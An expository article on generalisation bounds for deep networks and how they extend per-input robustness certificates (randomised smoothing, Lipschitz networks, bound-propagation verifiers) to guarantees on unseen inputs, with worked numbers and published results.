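# Generalisation bounds for deep networks and what they add to robustness certificates

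## A guarantee for one input and a guarantee for unseen inputs

Robustness certificates and generalisation bounds are mathematical guarantees about trained classifiers, the programs that sort images, sounds or texts into classes. A robustness certificate proves that no small change to one particular input, such as a photograph, can change the classifier's answer. A generalisation bound puts an upper limit on how often the classifier will be wrong on inputs that nobody has collected yet. A hospital needs both if it wants to know how often small disturbances could make its scan classifier give wrong answers next year. For deep neural networks, which are classifiers with many layers of adjustable numbers (weights), each guarantee is hard to obtain even on its own.

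### Training error and risk

A developer starts with n labelled examples, each an input x with its correct label y. The usual assumption is that all n came independently from one unknown probability distribution, the population, and that future inputs will come from it too. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, warns that the guarantees no longer hold if either part of this assumption fails. His example is a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and applied to tweets, which are also in English but come from a different population.

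Training adjusts the weights until the classifier f gives the right label on most of the n training examples. The training error is the share of these examples on which f(x) ≠ y. The risk is the probability that f errs on a new example from the population. Unlike the training error, it cannot be computed, because the population is unknown. The generalisation gap is the difference between the risk and the training error.

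A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the risk, computed from data. Because a sample may be unrepresentative, the bound holds only with probability 1 − δ, for some small δ that the user picks, such as 0.01. This probability refers to the draw of the sample, since the risk of a given classifier is a fixed number. If a hundred teams each took their own sample and computed a bound at δ = 0.01, on average at most one team would get a limit below the true risk, and that team would have no way of noticing.

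### A classifier fixed in advance

Take a classifier that somebody fixed before drawing the sample, such as a network downloaded from elsewhere, and try it on n fresh examples. On each one it errs with probability equal to its risk, so the trial amounts to n flips of a biased coin whose bias is the risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of heads can stray from the bias. With probability at least 1 − δ,

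risk ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 fresh examples and δ = 0.01, the added margin is 1.5 percentage points, so an observed error of 3% means a risk of at most 4.5%. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.8 points, and with 100 it is 15. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Reducing the chance that the bound fails from one in a hundred to one in a million widens the margin at 10,000 examples only from 1.5 points to 2.6.

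The proof is short, and it shows where independence comes in. Write Δ for the risk minus the observed error. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Applied to e^(λΔ), for any λ > 0, it gives

P(Δ ≥ t) ≤ E[e^(λΔ)] · e^(−λt).

Because the examples are independent, the expectation splits into a product of n factors, one per example. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/(8n²)), since a single error counts as either 0 or 1. The right-hand side is then at most e^(λ²/(8n) − λt), which is smallest at λ = 4nt, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives a family of bounds from this one argument by bounding the expectation in different ways. These include variance-aware versions, which can give a smaller margin when errors are rare, and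 the PAC-Bayes bounds used for networks with random weights.

### Choosing the classifier on the same data

None of this applies to the training error. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives any input the label of the closest training example. Its training error is zero unless identical inputs have different labels, because each training point is its own closest example, but its risk is usually well above zero. Seldin traces the failure to a loss of symmetry. A sample point and a future point are interchangeable when the classifier is fixed in advance, but not when it was trained on the sample, because swapping one training point for a new one would have produced a different classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the same reason for not training on the data used to calibrate a guarantee for unseen inputs.

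Nearest neighbour is an extreme case, but much milder selection also makes the bound unreliable. Suppose 1,000 classifiers all guess at random between two classes, so each has a risk of exactly 50%, and a developer keeps the one that does best on 100 examples. The chance that it makes 34 or fewer errors is about 59%. When that happens, Hoeffding's inequality, applied at 99% confidence as though this classifier had been the only candidate, wrongly puts its risk at 49.2% or less. A bound that should fail at most 1% of the time therefore fails about 59% of the time.

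The repair is to demand that the bound hold for every candidate at once. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. With M candidates, all of them fixed before the data came in, allow each a failure probability of δ/M. The chance that any of the M bounds fails is then at most δ, and so the bound holds for whichever candidate the developer ends up choosing, by whatever rule:

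risk ≤ observed error + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Searching among M candidates therefore adds a ln M term to the bound, which grows slowly with M. At 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the margin rises from 1.5 percentage points for one candidate to 2.4 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. The same term applies to a test set once someone uses it to choose a model. In Seldin's example, a team compares a neural network with a nearest-neighbour method on its test set and keeps the better one, so the winner's test error is no longer an unbiased estimate.

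The bound has a better rate when the chosen candidate makes no mistake on the sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) assumes this, and also that one of the M candidates is always right. A candidate whose risk exceeds ε makes no mistake on n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). Summing over the candidates gives a risk of at most (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n. For a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.2%, compared with 3.0% from the general formula.

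In the guessing contest, the corrected formula puts the winner's risk at 58% or less. This bound is true but vacuous, meaning no better than guessing at random, since a coin flip errs half the time. Seldin gives an example where more data would not help. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd date. The sample contains n of the 2n students, and the candidates are all 2^(2n) possible tables from ID numbers to "even" or "odd". Some table fits the sample perfectly, but its answers for the students outside the sample are no better than guesses. Those students make up at least half of the total, so the table's risk is at least 25% on average. With M = 2^(2n), the margin is at least √(ln 2), or 83 percentage points, however large n is.

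Deep networks tend towards this second case. Zhao points out that many of them have far more weights than training examples and can fit arbitrary labels, so bounds based on counting parameters are vacuous. The union bound is also loose because it adds up failure probabilities as if no two failures ever coincided, whereas similar classifiers tend to look better or worse than they are on the same samples. Seldin therefore attributes the risk of selection to the richness of the candidate set rather than the number of candidates.

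### Adversarial examples and certificates

The discussion so far concerns unaltered inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the classifier err, often too slightly for a person to notice. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes such alterations as taking little computation to find but rarely arising by chance unless they are large, so a good result on ordinary test images is no evidence that a classifier resists them.

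Any guarantee starts with a threat model, the set of changes the adversary may make to an input. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) uses a common one, which allows any change of Euclidean length up to a radius R. A robustness certificate at x is a proof that f gives the same answer at every point within R of x. Some methods derive the certificate from limits on how fast the network's outputs can change. Others use a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and their certificates hold only with high probability.

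A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate at that image guarantees that it will make the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore count an input as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly and the method certifies it at radius R. The certified error is the share of a dataset's inputs that fail at least one of these conditions.

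We can't infer anything about new images from a low certified error on the training images alone. The nearest-neighbour classifier shows why. Let d be the distance from a training point to the closest training point with a different label. Any input less than d/2 from the first point is nearer to it than to any point with another label, which proves that the classifier's answer cannot change there. Now suppose the training labels are coin tosses. For any radius R below half the smallest d in the training set, every training image is classified correctly and certified, so the certified error on the training data is zero. The labels of new inputs are also coin tosses, so the classifier is wrong on them half the time.

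Certificates on test images do not have this defect, but each still covers only the neighbourhood of its own image. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Their accuracies were almost identical, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Le and Cao then ran a leading verifier on the same 100 test images for every network. For one size of alteration, it certified 54% of the images on average, but the standard deviation across networks was 29 points, so ordinary accuracy was almost useless as a guide to certified robustness.

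They also split the 100 images in half to see whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation between halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on images of frost on Mars. The study is small, which may explain much of the Mars result. Hoeffding's margin for 50 images is 21 points at δ = 0.01, while the standard deviation across the Mars networks was only 5 to 12 points. Either way, 50 certificates were too few to rank those networks reliably on the next 50 images.

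### From certificates to unseen inputs

Two more probabilities extend the idea to the population. The adversarial risk is the probability that an adversary could alter a new input within the threat model so that the classifier errs. The certified risk is the probability that a new input is misclassified or not certified at radius R.

The certified risk is never the smaller of the two. If an input passes the test, then f is right at x and gives the same answer everywhere within R of x, so no permitted alteration can produce an error. Every input that an adversary could exploit is therefore among those that fail, and averaging over the population preserves the order. Failing the test is a yes-or-no event, just like an ordinary error, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to it without any change. This yields a chain:

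adversarial risk ≤ certified risk ≤ computed bound.

The first inequality holds whenever the certificates are valid, and the second holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data. If a network fixed in advance has a certified error of 40% on 10,000 fresh examples, its certified risk is at most 41.5%, and so is its adversarial risk. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) also extends a guarantee from certified examples to a population, but for random alterations instead of worst-case ones. Mustafa and colleagues take the same two steps using only the training data. They define a loss that is always at least as large as the adversarial loss, then use a PAC-Bayes bound to limit its average over the population.

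A bound on certified risk should be judged against a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Such a classifier is perfectly robust and trivial to certify, and with ten equally common classes its certified risk is 90%. A bound above 90% therefore doesn't show that a network does better than this trivial classifier, although Mustafa and colleagues, like many in the field, call a bound "vacuous" only when it exceeds 100%.

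Either inequality can be loose, and the remedies differ. Suppose a network's adversarial risk is 20%, its certified risk 45%, and the computed bound 60%. A perfect generalisation bound would bring the 60% down only to 45%. The 25 points between certified and adversarial risk come from inputs on which the network is robust but the method cannot prove it. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. Heavy data augmentation may make a network hard to fool without providing any way to prove it, and a linear classifier has an exact certificate for every input but may have tiny margins.

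In practice nobody knows the 20%. Attacks help to bound it, because every input on which an attack succeeds counts towards the adversarial error. On a given set of inputs, weak certificates can inflate the certified error by at most the difference between it and the error under attack.

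## How a robustness certificate for one input is computed

The gap between the certified error and the error under attack depends largely on the certification method. Most current results come from three methods. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. Lipschitz bounds limit how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. Verifiers follow the whole set of permitted inputs through the layers of a given network.

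### Randomised smoothing

Any classifier f, called the base classifier, can be turned into a smoothed classifier g, which the user deploys. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in x.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for g. Suppose f gives class A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then g returns A at every point whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

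R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. With the same σ, the radius is 1.16 at p = 0.99 and 0.13 at p = 0.6. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

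The proof finds the worst case for the base classifier f. When an adversary moves the input by a vector δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. All that is known about f is that its region for class A holds at least a share p of the original cloud, so the worst case is the region meeting this condition that holds the smallest share of the moved cloud. At any point, the ratio of the moved cloud's density to the original's depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The worst region therefore consists of the points where this ratio is lowest, which are all the points on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

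The noise along the direction of δ is a one-dimensional Gaussian, so this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move, the region holds a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the cloud, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, the adversary must move the centre of the cloud 0.64 towards the boundary before A can lose its majority.

A classifier with such a flat boundary could exist, so p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius. The true radius for a particular network may well be larger. The theorem holds for any f, so smoothing works with networks of any size and design.

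With more than two classes, the same formula holds if p is the probability of A and all the other classes are treated as one. A sharper version also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up class, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certificate has to come from a sample:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate A.
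2. Classify a larger, fresh batch of n copies and count how many get class A.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit on p that is wrong with probability at most α.
4. If the limit is above one half, insert it into the formula for R. Otherwise abstain.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses 50 copies for the first step and 1,950 new ones for the second. Reusing the first 50 would bias the second step's estimate, just as training error is a biased estimate of the risk.

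Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 copies get class A, and α = 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit of 0.894 for p, so the radius for σ = 0.5 falls only from 0.64 to 0.62. When the vote is close to unanimous, however, Hoeffding's inequality is looser than necessary, and the usual choice is the exact Clopper-Pearson limit for coin flips. If all n copies get class A, this limit excludes every p for which that result has probability below α. The probability is pⁿ, so the lower limit is α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, it is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, compared with 2.5σ from Hoeffding's inequality.

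No input can get a larger radius than this, however robust the classifier is there. The ceiling is 2.7σ with 1,950 copies and 4.3σ with a million. Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times the computation and raises the ceiling by only about half a σ. More noise would also raise the ceiling, but it hides what is in the picture. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues got their best result at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25. Their classifier had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 67% and a certified accuracy (100% minus the certified error) of 49%. For radius 3 they needed σ = 1, and clean accuracy fell to 44% and certified accuracy to 12%.

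Ordinary networks do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. A later approach puts a denoiser in front of an already trained network. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the network together count as the base classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) studies denoisers taken from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to estimate the noise in an image. Subtracting the estimated noise in one step leaves the clean image plus σ times the estimation error. This remaining error grows with σ and can make the image unlike those the network was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore trained the network on the noise patterns that confused it most, and reported the best certified accuracy to date for Euclidean alterations on three benchmarks,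 including ImageNet.

Smoothing has two drawbacks that no denoiser removes. First, each certificate may be wrong with probability α, and the deployed classifier must also estimate its vote by sampling, so even a correct certificate covers the classifier's answer only with high probability. Second, certification takes a lot of computation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) point out in *LipNeXt* that most researchers have tested smoothing on 1,000 images or fewer because each image takes thousands of passes through the network. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 ImageNet images, for which Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.01 is almost 10 percentage points. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reduces the certification step to a single pass, but its guarantee then holds only on average over future inputs, not for each one.

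### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. If a network is L-Lipschitz for a known L, a certificate can be computed from one forward pass, with no sampling and no chance that the certificate is wrong.

The network computes a score for each class and answers with the class that has the highest score. Let M be the margin, the top score minus the second-highest. If an adversary adds δ to the input, the vector of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖. To change the answer, some other class has to gain at least M on the top class. A move of the scores by a given length closes the gap fastest if it is split equally between raising the rival and lowering the leader. The gap then shrinks by √2 times the length of the move. The answer therefore cannot change while √2 L‖δ‖ is less than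 M, and the certified radius is

R = M / (√2 L).

With M = 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.35. The networks in this section have a Lipschitz bound built in, and Brau and colleagues show that smoothing provides one by adding noise. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability is a (1/σ)-Lipschitz function of the input. Dividing the gap between the Φ⁻¹ values of the top two classes by 2/σ gives exactly the radius of Cohen and colleagues.

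Most standard networks are also Lipschitz, but their constant is unknown and estimates of it are usually far too large. The simple estimate is the product of the layers' constants. For example, one layer might double the first of two numbers and halve the second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the estimate for the pair is 4, but the pair leaves the input unchanged, so its true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the estimate is about a million and the true constant is still 1, so the certified radius is about a million times smaller than the true constant would give.

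Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste. They rotate or reflect their input without changing any lengths, so their constant is 1 and the product over many layers is still 1. An ordinary training step would destroy this property, so Hu and colleagues turn each step into a small rotation and multiply the weight matrix by it. To save time, they compute only the first few terms of the rotation's power series. Once per pass through the training data, they remove the accumulated error by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, their network shifts some of its channels by one position, which also preserves lengths. They trained networks with up to two billion weights, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million.

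A useful certificate requires both a small constant and a large margin, so training has to enlarge the margins too. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one image. A standard network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

The method excludes standard transformers, the design behind current language models, because their attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, and the outputs can change arbitrarily fast. Some replacement layers limit this rate of change, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

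Errors in computing L can also invalidate a certificate. A common algorithm approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite a formal analysis that found several such flaws in a widely known certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

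### Bound propagation and complete verification

Verifiers start from a trained network. The threat model is usually an ℓ∞ bound, which allows every pixel value to change by up to ε at the same time. The permitted inputs form a box around the original input x.

Interval propagation, the simplest way to follow this box through the network, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints m and half-widths r, and the layer computes Wx + b, then its outputs have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the method applies it to both limits. The certificate holds if the lower limit for the correct class's final score is above the upper limit for every other class's.

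Interval propagation takes little more computation than an ordinary forward pass, but it ignores how values in the network depend on each other. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units u and v that both compute ReLU(x), and a margin of c − u + v. The true margin is always c because u and v are equal. Interval propagation only uses the fact that each unit lies between 0 and 1, which includes the impossible case u = 1 and v = 0, so it can only prove that the margin is at least c − 1.

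Linear bound propagation bounds each unit by linear functions of x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line ax for any slope a from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for u and the lower line for v, with a = 1/2, proves a margin of at least c − 1/2. With a = 0 or a = 1 the result is again c − 1, so optimising the slopes can tighten the bound. The verifier can remove the remaining error by treating negative and positive x separately. Both units are 0 when x is negative and equal x when x is positive, so the margin is c in both cases.

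Complete verifiers repeat this splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. They pick a unit whose input could have either sign, compute bounds for both cases, drop every case in which the margin is certainly positive and split the others again. Given enough time, this ends with a proof of robustness or an adversarial example. But 30 undecided units can produce over a billion cases, and the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast on all of them.

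The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, optimises the slopes by gradient ascent, includes the constraints from each split in the linear bounds and runs on graphics processors. It won the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems ranged from image classification to collision avoidance for aircraft. A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, tried an attack and then linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference, but splitting matters much more for proving robustness than for refuting it.

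The competition's problems are hard for verifiers, but the networks are small by current standards, with about 70,000 weights in the vision transformers. The proofs also depend on the software being correct. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94, a count that includes claimed violations without a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues add that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas networks run with rounding errors, so the result in borderline cases can depend on how the computation is carried out.

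### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives recent results for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes. The Lipschitz figures are from the largest networks of Hu and colleagues, who added images from a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training data. The verification figures are from networks that were trained to be easier to verify and that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art.

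| Dataset | Permitted alteration | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 72/255 (0.28) | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 68.6% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 108/255 (0.42) | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Complete verification | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
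| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Complete verification | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1 | Lipschitz | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 0.14 | Smoothing | not given | 56.1% | *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* |

Results for different norms are not comparable. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the Lipschitz rows. On ImageNet, at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by one brightness level moves the image a distance of 1.52, which is more than even the certificates at radius 1 cover.

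Smoothing still certifies more on ImageNet than Lipschitz networks do. At radius 0.14, smoothing with an ordinary network as the base classifier leads by 15 percentage points. At radius 1, Cohen and colleagues had already reported 37% in 2019, compared with 22.4% for the two-billion-weight network of 2026. Smoothing needs about 2,000 passes per image instead of one, although a pass through the two-billion-weight network takes more computation. Smoothing certified an answer for 70.1% of all images, and for 14% of all images the certified answer was wrong.

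In the tests with α,β-CROWN, the verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. At ε = 8/255, it ran out of time on 1.3% of them and decided the rest. The certified accuracy was 35.5%, so even if the network were robust on every undecided image, its accuracy under the best possible attack would be only 36.8%. A better verifier could therefore reduce the certified error by at most 1.3 percentage points.

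At ε = 2/255, the network in the table had 6.6% timeouts, so its true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, but 14.3% timeouts, so its true robust accuracy lies between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network may be more robust, but determining this would require more computing time. Over all six networks in this test, including two for a smaller version of ImageNet, the timeouts alone used the equivalent of 35 days on one machine.

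Networks trained only to withstand attacks do much better against them. Brau and colleagues report a best accuracy under attack of 74% on CIFAR-10, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. The usual threat model for this figure is ε = 8/255, at which the best network in the table has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The two numbers belong to different networks, so the 38-point gap is mainly accuracy lost by training a network that a verifier can handle, rather than a result of loose certificates. However, the 74% is not proven, and a stronger attack could lower it.

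## Turning certificates on a test set into a guarantee for unseen inputs

The certified accuracies in the last table are counts over particular test images. Such a count can be used to bound the certified risk without any theory of deep networks. An example passes if the classifier labels it correctly and the method certifies it at radius R. On n fresh examples, the number of failures behaves like the number of heads in n coin flips, regardless of the network's number of weights or training method.

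*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) treats the pass rate as a lower bound on the share of inputs on which the classifier is correct and robust, because a failure may only mean that the method found no proof.

### The exact hold-out bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a quick hold-out bound, but Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends using the coin-flip distribution itself. Suppose k of n test examples fail. For any supposed value q of the certified risk, a computer can work out the probability of seeing k or fewer failures. This probability falls as q rises, and the bound is the largest q that keeps it at δ or above:

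certified risk ≤ max { q : P(k or fewer failures in n trials at rate q) ≥ δ }.

Langford calls this binomial tail inversion. It is the Clopper-Pearson limit again, computed from test examples instead of noisy copies. The bound is wrong only if the sample contains so few failures that the probability of seeing that many or fewer was below δ, so it holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 test examples pass and δ = 0.05. If the certified risk were 41.5%, the probability of 4,000 or fewer failures would be about 1 in 800. At 40.8% the probability is about 5%, which matches δ, so the inversion gives 40.8% as the upper bound on the risk. With 95% confidence, at least 59.2% of the population would therefore pass, compared with 58.8% from Hoeffding's inequality.

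The difference between the exact bound and Hoeffding's grows when failures are rare, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the variance of a fair coin whatever the actual failure rate. With 100 failures in 10,000, the exact bound is 1.2% and Hoeffding's is 2.2%. With no failures, the exact bound is 0.03% and Hoeffding's is 1.2%. Langford mainly criticises a third method, the common interval of two standard deviations around the observed error. This interval has zero width after a perfect test score, however small the test set.

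The calculation above assumes one radius, fixed in advance. Smoothing and Lipschitz methods return a radius for every input, and developers usually report a curve of certified accuracy against R. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a classical result on empirical distributions, shows that Hoeffding's margin holds at every point on this curve simultaneously. A developer who picks R after seeing the results can therefore still claim the 58.8% in the example, but not the 59.2%.

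### Certificates that may themselves be wrong

A smoothing certificate is wrong with probability at most α, so some inputs may pass when they should not. The simplest correction is to subtract α. Let s be the probability that a new input passes, over both the draw of the input and the noise used to certify it. If the smoothed classifier is not both correct and robust at R on an input, that input passes with probability at most α. The share of inputs where the classifier is correct and robust at R is therefore at least s − α. With α = 0.001, the 59.2% in the example becomes 59.1%. Each test image needs independently drawn noise, since shared noise would make the outcomes dependent.

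A stricter correction makes all n certificates valid at once by allowing each a failure probability of α/n. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses this correction in one version of its method, which makes an estimate for each of n calibration points with confidence 1 − δ/n. For 10,000 images and a total failure probability of 0.001, each certificate is allowed a failure probability of one in ten million. This reduces the radii only slightly. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, the largest possible radius falls from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and the radius for a 90% vote shrinks by less than 1%.

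Both corrections concern the ideal smoothed classifier. The deployed classifier estimates its vote by sampling, so the probability that it returns the wrong class must also be subtracted.

### Reuse, selection and small samples

Langford presents the hold-out bound as a game in which a learner must convince a verifier. The learner must commit to a classifier without any knowledge of the test examples, and the bound otherwise requires only that those examples be drawn independently. Choosing the best of M networks on the test set breaks this rule. If all M existed before anyone looked at the test data, the union bound gives a valid guarantee for the chosen network once δ is replaced with δ/M. The table shows the guaranteed pass rate at δ = 0.05 when 60% of the test examples pass.

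| Test examples | Hoeffding | Exact bound | Exact bound, best of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.8% | 51.3% | 46.6% |
| 250 | 52.3% | 54.6% | 51.7% |
| 1,000 | 56.1% | 57.4% | 55.9% |
| 10,000 | 58.8% | 59.2% | 58.7% |

Choosing among ten networks weakens the guarantee by half a percentage point with 10,000 examples and by almost five points with 100, in addition to the nine points already lost to the small sample. The developer could also choose the network using half of the 10,000 examples and compute the bound on the other half, which gives about the same result as correcting for the choice among ten.

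Repeated tuning is harder to correct for because a developer who changes the network after each look at the test results never has a fixed list of candidates. Langford describes how to count candidates from the choices a learning algorithm makes along the way, and the same idea works here. If each look reveals only whether the new version beat the old one, then k looks can lead to at most 2ᵏ different networks. For 100 looks and 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's margin grows from 1.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who studies which images failed learns far more than one yes or no per look, and the count soon becomes too large to be useful. Researchers have compared methods on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years, so a bound computed from a published certified accuracy depends on how much earlier results on those images shaped the network.

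### How much certified robustness varies between training seeds

The ten networks that Le and Cao trained with different seeds differed enough in robustness for the choice among them to matter. They were four-layer residual networks with no special training for robustness. Training stopped once accuracy on the test set reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for the images of Mars, so the test data had influenced the networks before verification began. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of the 100 images.

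| Dataset | Permitted change per pixel (ε) | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Le and Cao compare this spread with the gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points, so they conclude that differences between seeds could explain many such results.

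That comparison is probably too harsh. The mean on MNIST falls by about 30 points each time ε rises by 0.001, so a standard deviation of 29 points corresponds to a difference of only about 14% in the size of alteration the networks withstand. Most papers in the survey concern networks trained for certified robustness, whose certified share may fall much less steeply as ε rises. Some of the spread may also come from the verifier, since an image it cannot decide within five minutes counts as uncertified. The study does show that one training run is not enough to compare two training methods.

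The MNIST networks kept almost the same ranking on both halves of the 100 images, so they really do differ in how much the verifier can certify. The ranking of the Mars networks was much less stable. Picking the best seed is legitimate with the correction for ten candidates, and on MNIST it would be well worth doing, although Le and Cao object to it altogether because it treats the seed as one more setting to tune on the test data. The guarantee applies only to the chosen network. If a hospital retrains its classifier with a new seed, the certified share could change by tens of points.

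### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces most of the computation behind a smoothing certificate with a proxy, a fast rule that approves an input if, for example, the network's top score exceeds a threshold. The method uses unlabelled inputs kept out of training to set the threshold high enough that the proxy rarely approves an input that smoothing cannot certify.

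The threshold must also allow for an adversary. If the proxy receives a noisy copy of the input, smoothing limits how much an alteration of length r can raise the probability of a false approval. To keep that probability within a tolerance a after the alteration, we need it to be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ) beforehand. For a = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7%. The calibration also counts one extra false approval for the future input.

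The guarantee is that, on average, at most a share a of future inputs are ones where an adversary changes the answer and the proxy still approves. Three features make this weaker than a hold-out bound on certified risk:

- The average runs over calibration sets as well as inputs, so the rate for one particular calibration set can exceed a. A hold-out bound holds for all but a share δ of samples.
- The limit applies to all inputs, not to the approved ones. On ImageNet the proxy approved 56.1%, so a limit of 5% of all inputs allows up to 8.9% of the approved ones to be false. The observed rate was 2.3% of all inputs.
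- Calibration uses no labels, so an approved answer may be stable and wrong.

In exchange, the whole procedure took 51 passes through the network per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those 51 were for the vote that determines the answer. Running the full smoothing certificate on inputs that the proxy rejected raised the approved share to 72.4%, but took 829 passes.

### Approximately global certificates

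A hold-out bound gives one figure for the whole population, but a network is usually more robust where it is more confident. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) give a separate bound for each confidence level. For each input in a sample, they record the network's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest alteration that changes the answer, as measured by a verifier or an attack.

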